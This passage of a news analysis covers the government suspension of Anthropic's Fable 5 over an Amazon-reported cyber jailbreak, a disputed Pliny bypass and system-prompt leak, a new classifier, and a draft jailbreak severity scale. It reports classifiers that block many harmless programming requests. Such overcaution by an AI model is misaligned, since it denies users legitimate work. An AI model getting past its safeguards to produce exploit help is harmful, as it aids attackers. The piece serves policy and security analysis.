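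Anthropic's description of the exploit code is also open to question. The company called everything the technique produced routine defensive work, but its account of Fable 5's safeguards lists developing exploits as a high-risk activity that Anthropic aims to block. Its statement of 12 June had not mentioned the code. The explanation may be innocent. Katie Moussouris, the security expert who read Amazon's report for Anthropic, said that the researchers had turned the model's output into scripts for testing whether a fix worked. Such a script may have to attack the flaw to show that it is gone, so the same code can help both defenders and attackers.

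### The government's case

The White House declined to comment for the Washington Post report *How Anthropic lost the White House's trust*, and most of the government's case comes from unnamed officials. One told Axios that the administration did not regard other models as threats to national security because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. This helps explain why the comparison with GPT-5.5 failed to persuade officials, who were worried about the model behind Fable 5's safeguards, which Anthropic had itself publicly described as dangerous.

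Officials had also begun to distrust Anthropic. According to the Post, they had approved a list of 111 organisations for early access to Mythos, then learned that roughly 50 others already had it. One of these was a South Korean telecommunications company that they suspected of ties to China. A person close to Anthropic said that Anthropic quickly revoked the South Korean company's access and had not withheld its name. The Defense Department, the CIA and the National Security Agency wanted export controls even before Amazon's report, but other officials thought this too drastic.

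David Sacks, the administration's former AI adviser, said publicly that the government had issued the order reluctantly after Amodei refused to act (Fortune, 2026). A senior official quoted in NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act* called export controls "a last resort". A source told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had paused access or fixed the problem instead of dismissing it. In Lawrence (2026), *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official also blamed the company's reaction.

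There is a good argument for acting before the evidence is complete, because a government can restore a suspended model within weeks but can't undo an attack on a bank or a hospital. If officials believed hostile states could copy what Amazon had done, each day of testing with the model still online gave those states another day to use it. Officials could think a short pause was justified without being sure the jailbreak was broad.

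On this argument, suspending Fable 5 protected people only if the model let attackers do harm they could not already do with other models. Comparing models does not take long, and Anthropic said on the evening of the order that it had already checked GPT-5.5. CAISI could have repeated the comparison over the weekend, but it is not publicly known whether officials asked it to. Stamos told the Post that Fable had got "the death penalty" for a speeding ticket. The suspension lasted more than two weeks, during which defenders who used Fable 5 to find flaws in their own software had to use something else.

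Nearly all the independent security researchers who spoke publicly about the order sided with Anthropic, and none seems to have defended the order. CyberScoop mentions another researcher who claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, but a second bypass would not show that either bypass was dangerous. Some outsiders agreed with the government in principle. Senator Mark Warner, who had favoured closer scrutiny of AI, told CyberScoop that restricting exports of the most advanced models might be warranted in some circumstances, but he objected that this decision had not come from a transparent process with consistent rules.

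### Which experts officials heard from

Moussouris says she was the only outside expert to read Amazon's report, according to The Register (2026). Anthropic, not the government, asked her to read it. Her background suited her to judge whether the output would help an attacker. She runs Luta Security, is well known for her work on bug bounties, and has advised the US government on cybersecurity. She has also given technical advice on the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on exports of weapons and of technology with military uses.

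She concluded that the researchers had asked for the kind of help defenders need every day, and she objected to calling it a bypass. Since Anthropic had chosen her, officials had some reason to want a second opinion. But according to Kahn, an unnamed source told Axios that the administration saw her as a "radical Democrat" and that asking her may have made matters worse. Her politics don't affect whether GPT-5.5 can find the same flaws, and the government could have checked that without trusting her.

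There is no public sign that anyone consulted experienced jailbreakers between Jassy's call and the order, though some may have tested Fable 5 before its launch. NDTV's list of the officials involved includes two cabinet secretaries, the White House cyber director and several senior aides, but nobody whose job is to test models. The officials may have had technical advice that has not become public. A practised jailbreaker could have told them that people find narrow bypasses of most new models, and explained what further tests would show whether this one was broad.

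### If the finder had been an outsider

Amazon's researchers had access to the government that few others who find flaws in models have. Their chief executive, Andy Jassy, was already due to speak to the White House and could reach the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, the same day. AI Central's newsletter article *Investor and Informant* points out that Amazon is also Anthropic's largest investor and main cloud provider, and sells competing models. It therefore had an investor's reason to keep quiet and a competitor's reason to speak up. Jassy told Bessent that he was concerned about the cyber capabilities of all leading models, so he doesn't seem to have singled out Fable 5.

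Pliny the Liberator also claimed to have got past Fable 5's safeguards that June, a month before claiming a technique that worked on every model. VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* reports that Pliny also claimed to have leaked the model's system prompt. Anthropic denied that the examples showed a real jailbreak of its core safeguards. Anthropic also thought little of Amazon's finding, but its opinion did not decide the outcome in that case. The comparison is imperfect, because the findings differed and Pliny's may have been weaker.

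An unaffiliated person with the same finding as Amazon could have written to Anthropic, which would probably have classed it as minor, or posted it online and hoped that an official noticed. The government would have been very unlikely to suspend the model within a day on that person's word. Ignoring the finding would have done little harm if Anthropic was right that it was minor, but if the government was right that it was serious, officials would have missed the warning because the finder had no contacts in government.

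### The new filter and what it blocks

The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. These decisions don't show what officials had concluded about the jailbreak, because they had also wanted Anthropic to account for everyone who had received Mythos. They may have been satisfied on that point while still thinking the bypass had been dangerous.

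Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. That figure covers only one technique and is little evidence of how well the classifier blocks new ones. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested the safeguards from before and after the change and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI had reached that view of the original safeguards in June, it would have been an argument against the suspension, but the only source for CAISI's opinion is Anthropic, the company it was testing.

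The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* notes that the new classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic has not said how many more, although it published such a figure for one of its earlier filters. It had already deliberately set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, to reduce the chance of missing a dangerous one. Security workers joked on launch day about what the model refused, and AI Central's *Grounded* mentions reports of it rejecting innocuous prompts outright.

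Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the weakness Amazon found, and that trying would only make the model worse for defenders. She seems to have been too pessimistic about blocking the technique but right about the harm to defenders. The benefit of the filter is less clear, because Fable 5 passes a blocked request to Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic says could find the same vulnerabilities. If that is true, the filter does little to stop an attacker unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards refuse the request.

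Anthropic also opened a programme on HackerOne for reporting possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, and said staff would monitor the main reporting channels day and night. It promised to give the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, and to tell officials about significant jailbreaks. An unaffiliated person who finds a jailbreak now has a clearer way to reach Anthropic. However, the government may still hear about the finding only if Anthropic considers it significant, and in June the two disagreed about whether a jailbreak was significant.

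### A scale for rating jailbreaks

Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a scale for rating jailbreaks. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes the scale as explicitly modelled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which software companies have long used to rate how serious a flaw is. Anthropic and its partners also want to agree on what counts as a universal jailbreak, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. Until they do, "no universal jailbreak" can mean different things in different reports.

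The draft has five Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) levels, from CJS-0 for a merely informative finding to CJS-4 for a critical one. Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Raters add up scores on four criteria. They can then raise the level if they think the total understates the danger, but they cannot lower it. Anthropic has not published a rating for Amazon's finding, but the public facts suggest roughly what it would be.

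| Criterion | What earns a high score | How Amazon's finding would probably score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The jailbreak takes attackers far beyond the tools they already have | Zero if Anthropic's tests are right, and uncertain otherwise |
| Breadth | The same technique works on many targets and kinds of attack | Above zero, since it found several flaws, but nobody has published a wider test |
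| Ease of weaponization | Turning the technique into an attack takes little work or skill with models | Mixed, since the prompting was simple but the researchers did some steps by hand |
| Discoverability | The technique is public or very easy to find | High, since newspapers described it within days |

A jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain is rated CJS-0, regardless of its other scores. Amazon's finding would get that rating if Anthropic's comparison with other models was sound. It could rate much higher if the technique could unlock something that only Mythos can do, partly because the technique is so simple. In June Anthropic cited that simplicity as a reason not to worry, but its own scale treats simpler jailbreaks as more severe when there is any capability gain.

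A jailbreak's rating can also change even if the model doesn't. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw then would have been rated severe, because no other tool could find it. Today the same jailbreak would be rated CJS-0, because every scanner detects the flaw.

With the scale, Anthropic and the government could have stated their disagreement in common terms, but someone would still have had to measure the capability gain. A developer has a reason to underrate jailbreaks of its own model, and a competitor has a reason to overrate them. CAISI or another tester without a commercial stake could measure the gain if it had the jailbreak technique, access to the model and enough time. Anthropic published the scale as an early draft around the time Fable 5 returned, and no agreed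 version seems to have appeared since.
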